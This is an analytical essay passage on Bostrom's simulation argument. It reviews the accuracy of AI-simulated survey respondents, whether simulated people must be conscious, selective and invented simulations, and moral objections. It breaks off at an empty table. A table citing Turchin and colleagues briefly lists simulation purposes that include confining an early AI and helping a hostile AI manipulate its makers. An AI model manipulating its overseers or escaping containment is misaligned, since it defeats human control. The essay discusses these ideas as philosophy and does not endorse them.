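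The US pharmacy chain CVS is one of Simile's main customers. 虎嗅网 reports that Simile built 400,000 digital twins for CVS to help get patients to take their medicines as prescribed. CVS's investment arm owns part of Simile, so the contract is weaker evidence of the product's value than a purchase by an unconnected company would be.

Simile's rival Aaru, worth nearly $1 billion, relies less on interviews and builds simulated populations quickly from public and licensed data. Its clients include McDonald's and the accounting firm EY. Aaru reproduced a complex EY survey in one day with results close to the original, but it misjudged the 2024 US election.

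*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists other uses of synthetic respondents, including testing policies, drafting questionnaires, and sometimes replacing human participants in published research. *Conditional Endorsement* is an example of policy testing, in which simulated adults with different skills judge Canada's national AI strategy. Other researchers have simulated efforts to reduce vaccine hesitancy and the positions diplomats take on international events.

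Some organizations that could use the method refuse to. Pew Research Center, a leading US polling organization, does not create or model public opinion with AI. "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys," writes Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. Pew's refusal has not kept others from building businesses around the method, and voluntary abstention from running ancestor simulations would face the same difficulty in a mature civilization.

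### How accurate the imitations are

Pew tested the method on nearly 300 questions from three recent questionnaires. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Hou and Wang report that the share of twins who chose an answer was off by about 12 percentage points on average. A poll of eleven randomly chosen people would have about the same average error on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

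Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, turn this kind of comparison into a formal measure. If a share θ_k of the population would choose option k, the expected squared error of a poll of n random people, added up over all the options, is V/n, where

V = Σ θ_k(1 − θ_k)

A simulator is as accurate as a poll of r = V/G people, where G is its average squared error over many questions and V is the expected squared error of a one-person poll, both summed over the answer options. For a question that splits 60 to 40, V is 0.48. On such questions, a simulator equivalent to 23 people would typically miss each share by about 10 percentage points, while a real poll of 1,000 people would miss by about 1.5.

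Bang and colleagues asked sixteen models to estimate the percentage of a population that would choose each survey answer. The table compares the results with those of some simpler ways to predict a survey.

| Source of the prediction | Questions | Worth in random respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 961 older questions | 4 |
| Real answer from another population | 961 older questions | 10 |
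| Best single model | 961 older questions | 23 |
| All sixteen models combined | 961 older questions | 25 |
| Best single model | 250 new poll questions | 49 |
| Same question asked a few weeks earlier | 44 weekly poll questions | 286 |

The models had probably memorized some of the older results. The best model was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, whose results are widely published, but between 13 and 79 on the other survey programs. The new polls took place after every model's training had ended. The models did better on them partly because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models are more accurate.

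Language models also simulate answers to familiar questions more accurately. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a synthetic poll came within about two points of a real one on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races, in which synthetic data missed the margin by 8.3 points and polling averages missed it by 6.4. Verasight, which published both reports, has an interest in these results because it sells surveys of real people, but the results are consistent with Pew's.

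### Groups and individuals

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) used ten surveys from the United States and Canada to test whether three leading models could show how groups differ, which a simulation might do even if it gets the national average wrong. Using the survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models' answers were worse for people with little education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

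Bang and colleagues got a better result with US political polls. Their strongest model estimated a subgroup's answers as accurately as a poll of 27 of its members would, while using the poll's overall result as the estimate was only as accurate as polling 15. When they gave the model the overall result, its estimates became as accurate as a poll of 163 members. The results probably differ from Ratto's partly because Democrats and Republicans disagree so much about politics that the national average doesn't predict either group's answers well. Ratto's surveys also covered subjects such as health and technology use, where the average may be closer to each group's answers.

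In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model that can run on a laptop also predicted survey answers slightly better than the national average did. On new questions from surveys of a kind it had seen in training, its predictions were off by about 4.5 percent of respondents, compared with 5.6 percent for the national average.

The errors go in different directions. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models make groups look too similar, especially religious and ethnic groups. Ratto saw both problems, depending on the topic, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways. A user therefore cannot correct the results with one simple adjustment.

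Individuals are even harder to imitate. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared models' answers with those of the real person whose profile the model had received, and with the average answer for that type of person. The two models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average for the type, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the individual's answers. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the average for their type, so the simulated people were more typical than real ones.

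This may explain why digital twins can score well in some studies and badly in others. Toubia (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. The twins correctly predicted 72 percent of the answers held back for testing, which is 88 percent as often as people matched their own earlier answers when they took the survey twice. If most people of a certain type give the same answer, a twin can be right most of the time without capturing anything specific to the person it models. A more recent study, covered in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), found that twins do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they are modeled on.

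Models have done better at predicting experiments. Hou and Wang describe a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of US survey experiments. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, though the effects were typically smaller than predicted. In a secondary set of very large studies, the correlation was only 0.39. A company could use such forecasts to choose which of ten messages to test first, but it should not rely on them to predict how much the best one will increase sales.

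### Why more agents don't mean better answers

If simulated people are so cheap, a client could order millions of them. But as with repeated runs of a simulated war, larger numbers don't correct the model's own mistakes. Hou and Wang write the expected squared error of an average over M simulated answers as

σ²/M + b²

where σ² is the variance of the answers and b is the gap between what the model tends to answer and the truth. Only the first term shrinks as M grows.

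In their example, 45 percent of real people would say yes, but each simulated person says yes with a probability of 50 percent. If a researcher generates 100 answers, a standard 95 percent confidence interval will include the true value 81 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers, it will include the true value only 11 percent of the time, because the larger simulation narrows the interval around the wrong answer of 50 percent.

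The same thing happens in practice. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so using several helps little, and the sixteen in the table were together worth barely more than the best one alone.

Careful construction of a simulated survey sample can make its results more consistent without making them match people's answers. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, generating 21 synthetic datasets and collecting three human samples. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on their research network's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarizes the results. When they asked for all the respondents in a single prompt, the results passed 59 percent of the tests of consistency between waves. The pass rate rose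 to 86 percent when they first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, almost the same as the 87 percent for humans. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 50 percent in nearly all conditions.

Information about real people does help. In a set of weekly polls, Bang and colleagues found that the best model, given no such information, was as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. This rose to 38 when they showed it the real results of three other questions from the same survey, and to 50 when they showed it half of the survey. Simulating a panel of sixteen individuals was not consistently better than asking the model for the percentages directly, so a client who only wants to know how many people will buy a product may not need simulated individuals.

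This limit on numbers could disappear as models improve. Once M reaches σ²/b², random error is no larger than the model's own error, and further answers add little. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, this happens at 25 answers if the model is off by 10 percentage points, but at 250,000 if it is off by 0.1 points. More accurate simulators would give researchers a reason to run many more simulated people.

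### Whether agents react to new circumstances

Historical research would require simulated people who not only give accurate survey answers but also respond to changed situations. A historian might use them to find out what would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived. But a language model trained on accounts of 1914 may predict war simply because those accounts include it.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for this kind of repetition with well-known economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points. If the other player refuses, both normally get nothing, yet people often reject low offers. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused received 40 points. A player who wanted as many points as possible should therefore reject every offer below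 40. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold for accepting offers at 40. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never developed a threshold.

In another game, four players decide how much to contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. Human players start by giving about half of what they have and then give less. Eight of eleven models started at about the human level, but none ended at it. Small changes in presentation also affected the models' choices far too much. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two choices in a game about cooperation, one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

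These models were fairly small and ran on one consumer graphics card, and only the one trained for reasoning passed the ultimatum test. Larger reasoning models may well do better. But Li and Tao point out that much of what people do depends on laws, prices, institutions and what information reaches them, and many simulations reduce all of this to agents sending each other messages. Better models alone would not solve this problem, since someone rerunning 1914 would have to model railways, armies and newspapers as well as conversations.

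### What present demand says about the second possibility

People began using language models to simulate each other almost as soon as the models could do it, and they are paying for the results while those are still unreliable. This is evidence that the wish to simulate people is common and that people will act on it before the technology is perfect. It counts against any explanation that says advanced civilizations wouldn't run ancestor simulations because beings like us would never bother. But the success of companies such as Simile only indirectly supports Bostrom's remark that many people today would run ancestor simulations, because these companies sell something very different.

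Customers for these simulations want to know what living people will buy or how they will react to a policy. They can stop the program when they have the answer, and they don't need a complete history to get it. A mature civilization with similar commercial interests would simulate its own citizens, since they would buy its products.

Buyers of simulated people also choose cheap imitations of behavior, which can answer a questionnaire without any experience behind the answers. Nobody can buy a conscious simulation today, so this choice does not show that people will never want one. The market does show that some of the most obvious uses do not depend on consciousness, so ancestor simulations would need a different motive, such as curiosity about particular lives or the wish to bring back the dead.

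Present imitations of people are inaccurate, which could eventually create demand for more detailed ones. So far, though, the largest improvements have come from better information about the people being simulated, such as interviews and real survey results, and clients can get more of that without simulating brains. Interviews and surveys aren't available for most of history, so a simulator would have to work out what people believed by modeling how human minds develop in their conditions. Nobody knows how detailed that model would need to be, and today's systems don't test this because they learn from text that people have already written.

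The market is also poor evidence of what unusual people would do. Companies' choices reflect what a typical paying customer wants, but if complete histories take little computing, a single enthusiast could run enough of them to matter. Such a person might exist even if every company always preferred cheap imitations.

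## Whether models without conscious experience would do instead

The substitution argument starts from the idea that most people who would want to simulate the past may not need the simulated people to be conscious, just as companies that sell simulated customers don't need the customers to be. Simulators usually want correct statistics or behavior. If a program with no conscious people in it can supply these with less computation, they will use it. Ancestor simulations would then be rare even if nobody banned them and everyone remained curious about history.

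### Which purposes require experience

Statistical questions don't seem to require models with conscious experience. A model of how a plague affects wages can represent each worker by a few numbers, such as age, trade and pay, and a historian can use it whether or not the simulated workers feel anything.

Predicting an individual is harder because group averages don't show what a particular minister would have done in 1914. Today's language models also imitate types of people much better than they imitate individuals. But a historian would still need only the minister's decision, so the simulated minister would have to be conscious only if no unconscious program could predict that decision correctly.

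Keith Harris makes a similar point about strategic intelligence. His paper *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that simulators would abstain for fear of being shut down. He sees no obvious reason why a civilization couldn't get the same intelligence from programs that need less computation, including simulations with shorter histories and no conscious beings. He doesn't explain how such a program would work. If the aim is to learn what kind of AI a species will build, the program may have to predict what a few engineers and politicians decide, which is as hard as predicting the minister.

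People who want company may care about their companions' experience for its own sake. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Bostrom, the host Spencer Greenberg says that talking to an AI would lose much of its meaning for him if the AI felt nothing. Bostrom replies that people might stop thinking about the question once they were used to such companions. He compares them to philosophers who believe that nobody is conscious, because they think the concept is confused, but who live much like everyone else. Bostrom may be right about most people, but the second possibility requires him to be right about nearly everyone who has the resources to simulate the past.

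Even someone who insists on conscious company has little reason to simulate ancestors. Bostrom says that AI companions might be conscious, and that designers could make them better friends than most people are. Unless someone wanted to meet a particular medieval farmer, a faithful simulation of him would probably be dull by comparison.

Restoring the dead does require conscious experience. A program that only talks like someone's mother doesn't give her any more life. But she might not have to live through her past again. Bostrom mentions that simulators could skip parts of a life and give the person false memories of the missing time. In principle they could skip her whole past and start with her waking up with memories assembled from records and guesswork. She would be conscious, but nobody would have lived through a simulated history. This would work only if someone could compose decades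 of consistent memories without simulating the life that would produce them.

Some purposes also depend on how a result comes about. Greenberg gives the example of a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, even if it is very good. Bostrom expects such considerations to matter more in a world where machines do all the useful work, and he includes honoring one's ancestors among them. Neither applies this to simulations, but a civilization that replayed its past to honor its ancestors might think that a reenactment without conscious people would fail to do so.

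### Whether accurate behavior requires a conscious mind

The main reply to the substitution argument is that the substitutes would be conscious too. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene argues that simulated people will behave as real people would only if the computation governing them nearly matches the computation in a human mind. If minds depend only on computation, as substrate independence implies, those simulated people would be conscious, and simulators who needed accurate behavior could not avoid creating conscious experience.

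The doubtful step is inferring the same computation from the same behavior, since two programs can give the same answers by different methods. One program might multiply two-digit numbers by carrying digits, while another looks up the answer in a table of 8,100 products. Bostrom's modest form of substrate independence doesn't include this inference.

A table of stored replies would not work for human conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible remarks of 100 words. Even if only one in 10^100 made sense, that would leave 10^300, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A program that must respond sensibly to anything has to work out its responses, and the more situations it has to handle, the more likely its calculations are to resemble thought. Greene's claim is most plausible for a simulated person who has to pass every possible test.

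Few purposes are that demanding. An economist can predict from theory that depositors will rush to withdraw their savings from a failing bank, without modeling what any of them thinks. But the AI theorist Yudkowsky, in his 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, argues from the history of astronomy that the best predictions require something closer to simulation. Early astronomers used cycles and epicycles that bore little resemblance to the real solar system. Later models tracked a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment, and were accurate enough for astronomers to infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Yudkowsky suggests that the most accurate model of a person may likewise be a simulation detailed enough to be a person.

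But the astronomers' model of Uranus included little more than its mass, position and velocity. It left out the planet's weather and interior because they hardly affect the orbit. What a model of a person can leave out also depends on what it is meant to predict. A record of habits may be enough to predict which train a commuter will take, but predicting the commuter's diary entry about the journey could require memories, moods and reasons. A program that contained all of these might well be conscious.

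A simulator could also use detailed models for a few people and coarse ones for everyone else. Suppose that Greene is right that accurate models of individuals must be conscious, and that the outbreak of the First World War depended on 200 officials over five weeks. Each run would then contain about 19 years of conscious experience, and a study of 9,900 runs would contain about 190,000 years. One complete history contains 5 trillion years, about 26 million times as much as the whole study. So even if Greene is right, historians may not need to simulate everyone in detail.

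### Creating people by accident

In his post, Yudkowsky mainly warns that an AI might create people unintentionally. An AI that tries to explain human behavior as accurately as possible has to explain why people talk about having experiences. If asked whether it was conscious, its model of Yudkowsky would answer yes, for much the same reason that he does. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently powerful AI would probably create such a person automatically unless something made it avoid doing so.

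Bostrom calls moral wrongs that take place inside a computer's own processing "mindcrime". Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI trying to predict a man called Fred. The AI's model could be a person without being Fred, or even human. If Fred might be unhappy, the AI may test thousands or millions of hypotheses about unhappy versions of him. Those versions might suffer while they run, and the AI would erase them when new evidence ruled them out.

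Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows whether an efficient model that deals in probabilities and abstractions would be conscious. The elements a programmer calls abstract are still part of the computation, and the whole system may be sentient. He would like a test that identifies programs that are definitely not people. It could miss many of them as long as it never cleared a person, but he knows of no useful test like this. A commenter asks why the AI couldn't devise one itself, and the reply is that it would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

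*The Interests of Digital Minds* also acknowledges that there are no clear and generally accepted criteria for when a system has experiences. A mature civilization may have found some. If it hasn't, its historians could mistakenly believe that the people in their models weren't conscious.

This weakens the substitution argument's assumption that models requiring little computation have no conscious experience, but it gives little reason to expect more simulations of complete histories. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that considers trillions of hypotheses that are themselves people. If it ran a trillion of them for one minute each, they would have about 1.9 million years of experience in total. An AI would have to do this about 2.6 million times to match the experience in one ancestor simulation. The experiences might also be very unlike ours, since a model built to predict what someone will buy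 wouldn't need to simulate their childhood or sleep.

### Selective simulations and shadow people

A simulator who wants conscious people could still use models without conscious experience for most of the population. In what Bostrom calls a selective simulation, only one person or a small group is conscious. Everyone else is a shadow person, simulated just well enough that the conscious people notice nothing odd.

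Shadow people have an easier task than the people in a research simulation, because they only have to avoid arousing suspicion, not do what real people would have done. A stranger on a train might only need to look right and read a newspaper, but a spouse would have to stay convincing through decades of close attention. In his FAQ, Bostrom points out that simulators would have direct access to the conscious person's mental states and could anticipate where that person's attention was about to turn. Unlike a human deceiver, they could then fill in a shadow person's past just before the conscious person asked about it.

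Bostrom also mentions dreams as evidence that even a human brain can produce a world that seems real to the person in it. He is discussing the simulated environment, but dreams contain other people too, and one brain produces both the dreamer and everyone else in the dream. However, the comparison overstates how convincing shadow people would be, because dreamers accept conversations that would alarm them when awake.

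It is unclear how much computation shadow people would save. Harris expects a simulation with conscious beings to take vastly more than one without, but he is comparing complex worlds with relatively simple ones, so we can't infer from this how much a convincing unconscious spouse would require. Bostrom made the same point about shadow people in 2003, adding that it was not even obvious that anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious.

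Bostrom suggests in the FAQ that simulators might run such background characters only when a key person meets them (he also discusses these characters in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*). This could still create a good deal of experience. Suppose the key person is awake for sixteen hours a day and spends four of them talking to one other person at a time. If the simulator models those others in full during the conversations, they have a fifth of all the waking experience in the simulation. Each would be conscious for short periods and have invented memories of the time between.

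### Why single-person simulations would have to be so numerous

A complete history contains about 100 billion people, while the smallest selective simulation contains one. If simulators run M single-person simulations for every complete history, the share of all simulated people who live in the single-person kind is

M/(M + 10^11)

If there are a billion single-person simulations for every complete history, they contain only 1 percent of simulated conscious people. The share reaches half at 100 billion simulations and 91 percent at a trillion. Bostrom therefore thinks we should believe we are in a selective simulation only if we think such simulations far outnumber complete ones. Fewer would be needed if each contained more conscious people. With 200 in each, 500 million simulations would contain as many conscious people as one complete history.

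Selective simulations are also an inefficient way to create conscious people, because the computation for the shadow people serves only a few minds. Suppose a single-person simulation needs k shadow people, and each takes a fraction s of the computation that a conscious person takes. The total computation per conscious person, as a multiple of what one conscious mind takes, is

1 + ks

If k is 1,000 and s is 1 percent, this comes to 11. The figure for a complete history is 1, because it needs no shadow people. A simulator would then have to devote eleven times as much computing power to single-person simulations as to complete histories to put equal numbers of people in each.

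On the other hand, someone who is interested in only one life has no reason to simulate 100 billion. On these figures, a single-person simulation takes about one nine-billionth of the computation of a complete history, so many more people could run one. The total number of conscious people created depends on how many people want each kind of simulation. If a trillion people each ran ten single-person simulations for fun, they would create 10 trillion conscious people. One historian who ran 9,900 complete histories would create almost a quadrillion, about a hundred times as many.

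### When substitution would be enough

Substitution alone would make the second possibility true only if nearly everyone with enough computing power to run a complete history were satisfied with unconscious models or simulations with only a few conscious people. Saving computation is a strong motive only if conscious minds take a lot of it. By the 2003 paper's high estimate, a planet-sized computer could run a complete history in 15 microseconds, so even a substitute that took no computation would save almost nothing, and anyone who slightly preferred conscious people could simulate them instead.

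If consciousness depends on cell chemistry, a study of 9,900 complete histories would take 172 days. A model that left out the chemistry and needed a thousandth of the computation would finish in about four hours, and most researchers would surely use it. Researchers are therefore most likely to use models without consciousness if consciousness takes a great deal of computation and accurate behavior takes little. If Greene is right that accurate behavior requires nearly as much computation as a mind, leaving out consciousness would save little.

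Even with a large gap, a few exceptions could matter. Someone who insisted on simulating conscious people could run about 21,000 complete histories a year on one planet-sized computer, at 25 minutes each. If one civilization in ten matures, and one mature civilization in a thousand has one person who does this for a year, there would be about two simulated histories for every original, and two thirds of all people would be simulated. Substitution would therefore keep simulated people in the minority only if almost nobody still had a reason to want conscious simulations. People who want to bring back everyone who ever died, or to honor them, may have such a reason.

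If civilizations run selective simulations, the second possibility could also be true without simulated people being rare. Suppose that one civilization in ten matures and that no mature civilization ever runs a complete history. There are then ten original histories for each mature civilization, with a trillion unsimulated people in total. If mature civilizations run an average of more than a trillion single-person simulations each, most people with experiences like ours are simulated even though nobody has run an ancestor simulation, so Bostrom's second and third possibilities are both true. At the 2003 paper's high estimate, and with shadow people raising the computation elevenfold, one planet-sized computer could run a trillion such simulations in less than two milliseconds. A civilization of ten billion people would reach that number if each person ran a hundred.

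## Invented, altered and alien histories in place of ancestors

A civilization might want to simulate whole worlds of conscious people but have no interest in its own past. Novelists and game designers already invent most of their characters, and a technologically mature civilization could do the same. It would then run simulations, but not of its ancestors. The effect on Bostrom's argument depends on how closely the invented people resemble us.

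### Four kinds of history

A simulator could choose among four kinds of content:

- the actual past, reconstructed as closely as the records allow
- altered versions of that past, such as a twentieth century in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives
- invented worlds, which may be realistic or full of magic
- the histories of other species, including ones that might have evolved somewhere but never did

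Bostrom counts simulations of both the actual past and altered versions of it as ancestor simulations. In his 2003 paper, he refers in the abstract to a civilization's "evolutionary history (or variations thereof)", and in the introduction he includes simulations of people like the simulators' forebears. He doesn't explain this wording, but his argument depends on it. If only exact replays counted, gaps in the records would be enough to make the second possibility true, even if almost everyone like us lived in a slightly inaccurate simulation. Similarly, Chalmers requires a simulation of an individual to be "humanlike", which means simulating a way that a human being might have been, but it doesn't have to copy anyone who ever lived.

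It is unclear how much a simulator can change before the result stops being a variation. Presumably a history in which Rome never fell qualifies, but one in which octopuses build the cities doesn't. The boundary is unimportant to Harris in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. He writes about ancestor simulations to discuss simulations that resemble our universe in scale and complexity, whether or not they repeat historical details. That suits his argument about the risk of being shut down, since a civilization of octopuses could use as much computing power as ours and build simulations of its own.

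Only some of the reasons for not simulating ancestors therefore apply to the other kinds of history. If simulating conscious civilizations is too dangerous or takes too much computing power, simulators have a reason to avoid all four kinds of history. If they are only bored with their own past, they might use the same computers to simulate invented or alien civilizations.

### Whether simulators would prefer to invent

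Some purposes favor simulating the simulator's own past. Restoring the dead would require the actual past. Researchers who study other species would also have a use for it, because it is the only history they could check their model against. Before trusting a program to predict how often intelligent species destroy themselves, they would probably test whether it could produce something like their own history, and those tests would be ancestor simulations.

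Simulations made for entertainment are more likely to depict invented worlds than real history. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, point out that most of the simulated worlds people enjoy contain magic, superpowers or a chance to save the world. They ask why anyone in a mature civilization would choose an ordinary life over that of a rock star or a wizard. Ordinary lives are repetitive, and many include illness, abuse or the early death of loved ones. A player who dislikes a game can quit, but the only evident way to quit our world is to die. Summers and Arvan also think a world made for pleasure would probably have more exciting physics than ours.

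Their argument is about biological brains connected to a simulation. It starts from panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something close to it is a basic property of matter. If that or a related view is true, digital people might have no experiences, and the only way to live in a simulation would be as a real brain in a vat. But the point about taste would also apply to digital people if someone designed their worlds for their enjoyment.

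Many simulators would have aims other than enjoyment. A historian, for example, might simulate a famine to study it. Some people also find ordinary life entertaining. The Sims, one of the best-selling series of computer games, is largely about furnishing houses and going to work. Summers and Arvan allow that some people might want to experience their ancestors' lives. Their evidence therefore suggests that worlds like ours would be a minority of simulations, but it doesn't show how small.

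The size of that minority matters more if they are right about brains, because a civilization then couldn't run billions of lives in a moment. Ten billion brains, each living one fifty-year life after another for ten million years, would live 2 × 10^15 lives. If one in a thousand of those lives resembled ours, they would equal the population of twenty complete histories. If one civilization in ten matured, these people in vats would outnumber ordinary people like us by two to one. That ratio requires every mature civilization to keep ten billion brains in vats for the full ten million years.

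### Turchin's list of purposes

Turchin and colleagues classify simulations by purpose and guess how many each purpose would require. They also distinguish simulations of a past civilization from those of possible and impossible worlds. The table lists their main purposes and estimates, and adds the kind of history that seems to suit each purpose best.

| Purpose | Estimated number of simulations | Most suitable history |
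|---|---|---|
| Confining an early AI to a virtual world | Ten to a few thousand | Any convincing world |
| Helping a hostile AI to manipulate its makers | Ten to a few thousand | The actual past |
| Working out what humans value | A few | Actual or altered past |
| Producing training data for an AI | Probably not many | Any detailed world |
| Making hostile AIs doubt that their world is real | Perhaps trillions | Altered pasts and other species |
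| Finding out why no aliens are visible | Many | Other species |
| Restoring the dead | Possibly one | The actual past |
| Entertainment | Most simulations, if present trends continue | Invented worlds |

Turchin and colleagues guess these numbers rather than deriving them from a model. The trillions of simulations are for Rolf Nelson's plan to deter hostile AIs. If the plan needed fewer simulations, or didn't work, that number would be much smaller.

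Still, some purposes on the list require worlds much like ours, even if the simulator has no interest in ancestors. A simulator who wants to study or influence newly created AIs needs civilizations that are about to build them. Turchin and colleagues conclude that if we are simulated, our simulation probably takes little computing power and centers on a few observers. They expect that it depicts a possible history near the creation of superintelligent AI, for science or entertainment. Another possibility is a simulation designed to contain as large a share of all observers as possible.

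### How small the share of worlds like ours would have to be

Suppose each simulating civilization runs a billion simulations of conscious populations, and only a million of them, or one in a thousand, simulate worlds like ours. If one civilization in ten matures, and one mature civilization in a hundred runs simulations, there are a thousand simulated histories like ours for every original history. This assumes that all the original civilizations also resemble ours.

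The table keeps those figures and changes only the share of simulations that resemble our world.

| Share of simulations like our world | Such simulations per simulating civilization | Simulated histories per original | Share of people like us who are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
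| 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Variety alone therefore doesn't keep simulated people like us in the minority. If 99.9 percent of simulations were about wizards, the rest would still outnumber the original histories.

The share could be far smaller if simulators picked worlds at random from everything they could imagine. Suppose a world resembles ours only if it matches on thirty independent yes-or-no features, such as whether its people sleep, use money or have two sexes, and each feature has an even chance of matching. About one random world in a billion would resemble ours. With forty features, about one in a trillion would, and most civilizations that ran a billion of these random simulations would never produce one.

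Writers borrow from the world they know, and readers like characters they can understand, so even fantasy novels are full of people who sleep in beds and pay for their drinks. But a single conspicuous difference, such as the presence of dragons, is enough to give the people in an invented world experiences unlike ours, however familiar the rest of it is. To make worlds like ours extremely rare, simulators would have to include such a difference in almost every simulation, even those run for research.

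### Simulators unlike us

In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom considers the objection that his argument is too focused on humans, since aliens might be simulating us. He replies that the simulation hypothesis already covers this case. If we live in a simulation, the civilization that built it is our "home" civilization by definition. Its members might resemble some alien species in our universe more than they resemble us, and their world might be very different from ours.

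Turchin and colleagues go further and argue that aliens are more likely than our descendants to be simulating us. They propose a "Universal Simulation Argument", in which either we live in a simulation or almost nothing in the universe creates simulations. Under this argument, human extinction wouldn't rule out simulated humans, because aliens might find our DNA long after we had died out and recreate us. Or Earth might never have existed, and some other intelligence might be trying out different starting conditions for evolution. Even if our descendants rejected simulations on moral grounds, other civilizations might still run them.

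Aliens who wondered why they saw no other civilizations would also have a reason to simulate species other than their own.

Suppose that a million species mature and each runs a billion simulations, divided equally among the other species. Each species then appears in about a thousand simulations by each of the others, or a billion in all, as many as if every species had simulated only itself. Bostrom's second possibility would be true because nobody would have run an ancestor simulation, yet nearly everyone would be simulated.

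More generally, let q be the share of unsimulated civilizations that resemble ours, and w the share of simulations that do. The number of simulated histories like ours for every original is then the overall number of simulations per original civilization multiplied by

w/q

If simulators want to know what real aliens are like, they will try to represent each kind of civilization as often as it occurs in nature. In that case w equals q, and the choice of alien subjects makes no difference. If they mostly invent beings that exist nowhere in nature, w can be much smaller than q.

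Turchin and colleagues compare alien simulators to people who make computer games about magical dragons. The comparison shows that creators can be very different from their creations, but it also illustrates why w might be small, because the games' designers were not trying to represent real species. Turchin and colleagues add that an infinite universe would contain many approaches to simulation. This makes it likely that someone simulates beings like us, but not that such simulations outnumber the originals.

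### Which observers to count

The 2003 paper focuses on ancestor simulations because the bland indifference principle is more secure when the simulated minds resemble our own. This principle is the step from "most people are simulated" to "we are probably simulated". It is easiest to accept if all the minds have exactly the same experiences, but Bostrom thinks it also holds for ordinary human minds with different experiences. He writes in the FAQ that it is less clear that any such principle applies to beings very unlike one another.

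This is an example of the reference-class problem, the question of which observers one should count oneself among. Suppose there are 100 billion unsimulated humans, 100 billion simulated humans, and 9.8 trillion simulated creatures with four arms who live under water. If the class contains all of them, 99 percent of its members are simulated. If it contains only humans, half are. A human who knows these figures should count only humans, because they can see that they don't have four arms. The choice is harder in practice because nobody knows what simulators make, or which differences from other observers are relevant.

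The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) discussed this with readers of his blog after publishing an email exchange with Bostrom. He suggested that the simplest reference class would contain only real and simulated people living in 2011, but thought that the class of beings relevantly like us was probably larger. A commenter asked why the year should matter when hair color doesn't, and concluded that anyone who defines a reference class is guessing at the simulators' motives.

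The commenter is right that motives matter, but the choice of which people to count need not be arbitrary. A feature changes the odds of being simulated only if it is more or less common among simulated people than among unsimulated ones. If a third of each group has brown hair, counting only brown-haired people does not change the ratio. But simulators might well prefer some periods to others, so counting only people who live in 2011 could change the ratio a great deal.

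Schwitzgebel also doubts that we must treat ourselves as interchangeable even with people who seem much like us. If 10,000 deluded people have believed they were Napoleon, the real Napoleon need not conclude that he is probably deluded, because his grounds for the belief differ from theirs. Bostrom answers that if everyone with our observations were simulated, we could be certain that we were. Our confidence should therefore approach certainty gradually as the simulated share approaches 100 percent, instead of jumping there when the last unsimulated person disappears. This reply depends on the simulated people having observations like ours. If a human knew that simulators made only four-armed swimmers, increasing the number of swimmers would give her no more reason to think she was simulated.

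## Moral objections to creating simulated people who suffer

A faithful simulation of human history would include its famines, plagues and wars, and conscious people would live through them. A mature civilization might refuse to run one for that reason alone, even if it were curious about its past and had the computing power. Bostrom suggests that advanced civilizations might all conclude that ancestor simulations are unethical because the people inside would suffer.

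There are several separate objections:

- The suffering may outweigh the good.
- Some lives may be too bad to create, however good the others are.
- The simulators deceive people who never agreed to take part.
- The simulators use those people for their own purposes.

Some moral objections rule out only a faithful replay of history, and a simulator could meet them by removing the worst suffering. The improved history can still contain billions of people much like us, so these objections do little to support the second possibility in Bostrom's simulation argument, that advanced civilizations run almost no ancestor simulations.

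### Whether the good outweighs the suffering

Dainton thinks some simulations would clearly be abhorrent, such as a world where everyone endures endless, pointless torment. He finds ancestor simulations harder to condemn, because human misery has been immense but so has human happiness, and most people are glad to have existed. He asks whether it might be immoral not to create simulated people if they would feel the same way. Bostrom is more cautious, saying that we tend to see great ethical value in the existence of the human race, so it isn't clear that creating one is wrong.

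Much depends on how many lives are bad, and how bad they are. Suppose that a share p of lives are bad, each with a value of −b, and the rest are good, each with a value of g. The total is positive if (1 − p)g is greater than pb, or

b/g < (1 − p)/p

| Share of lives that are bad | Value of b/g at which good and bad cancel |
|---|---|
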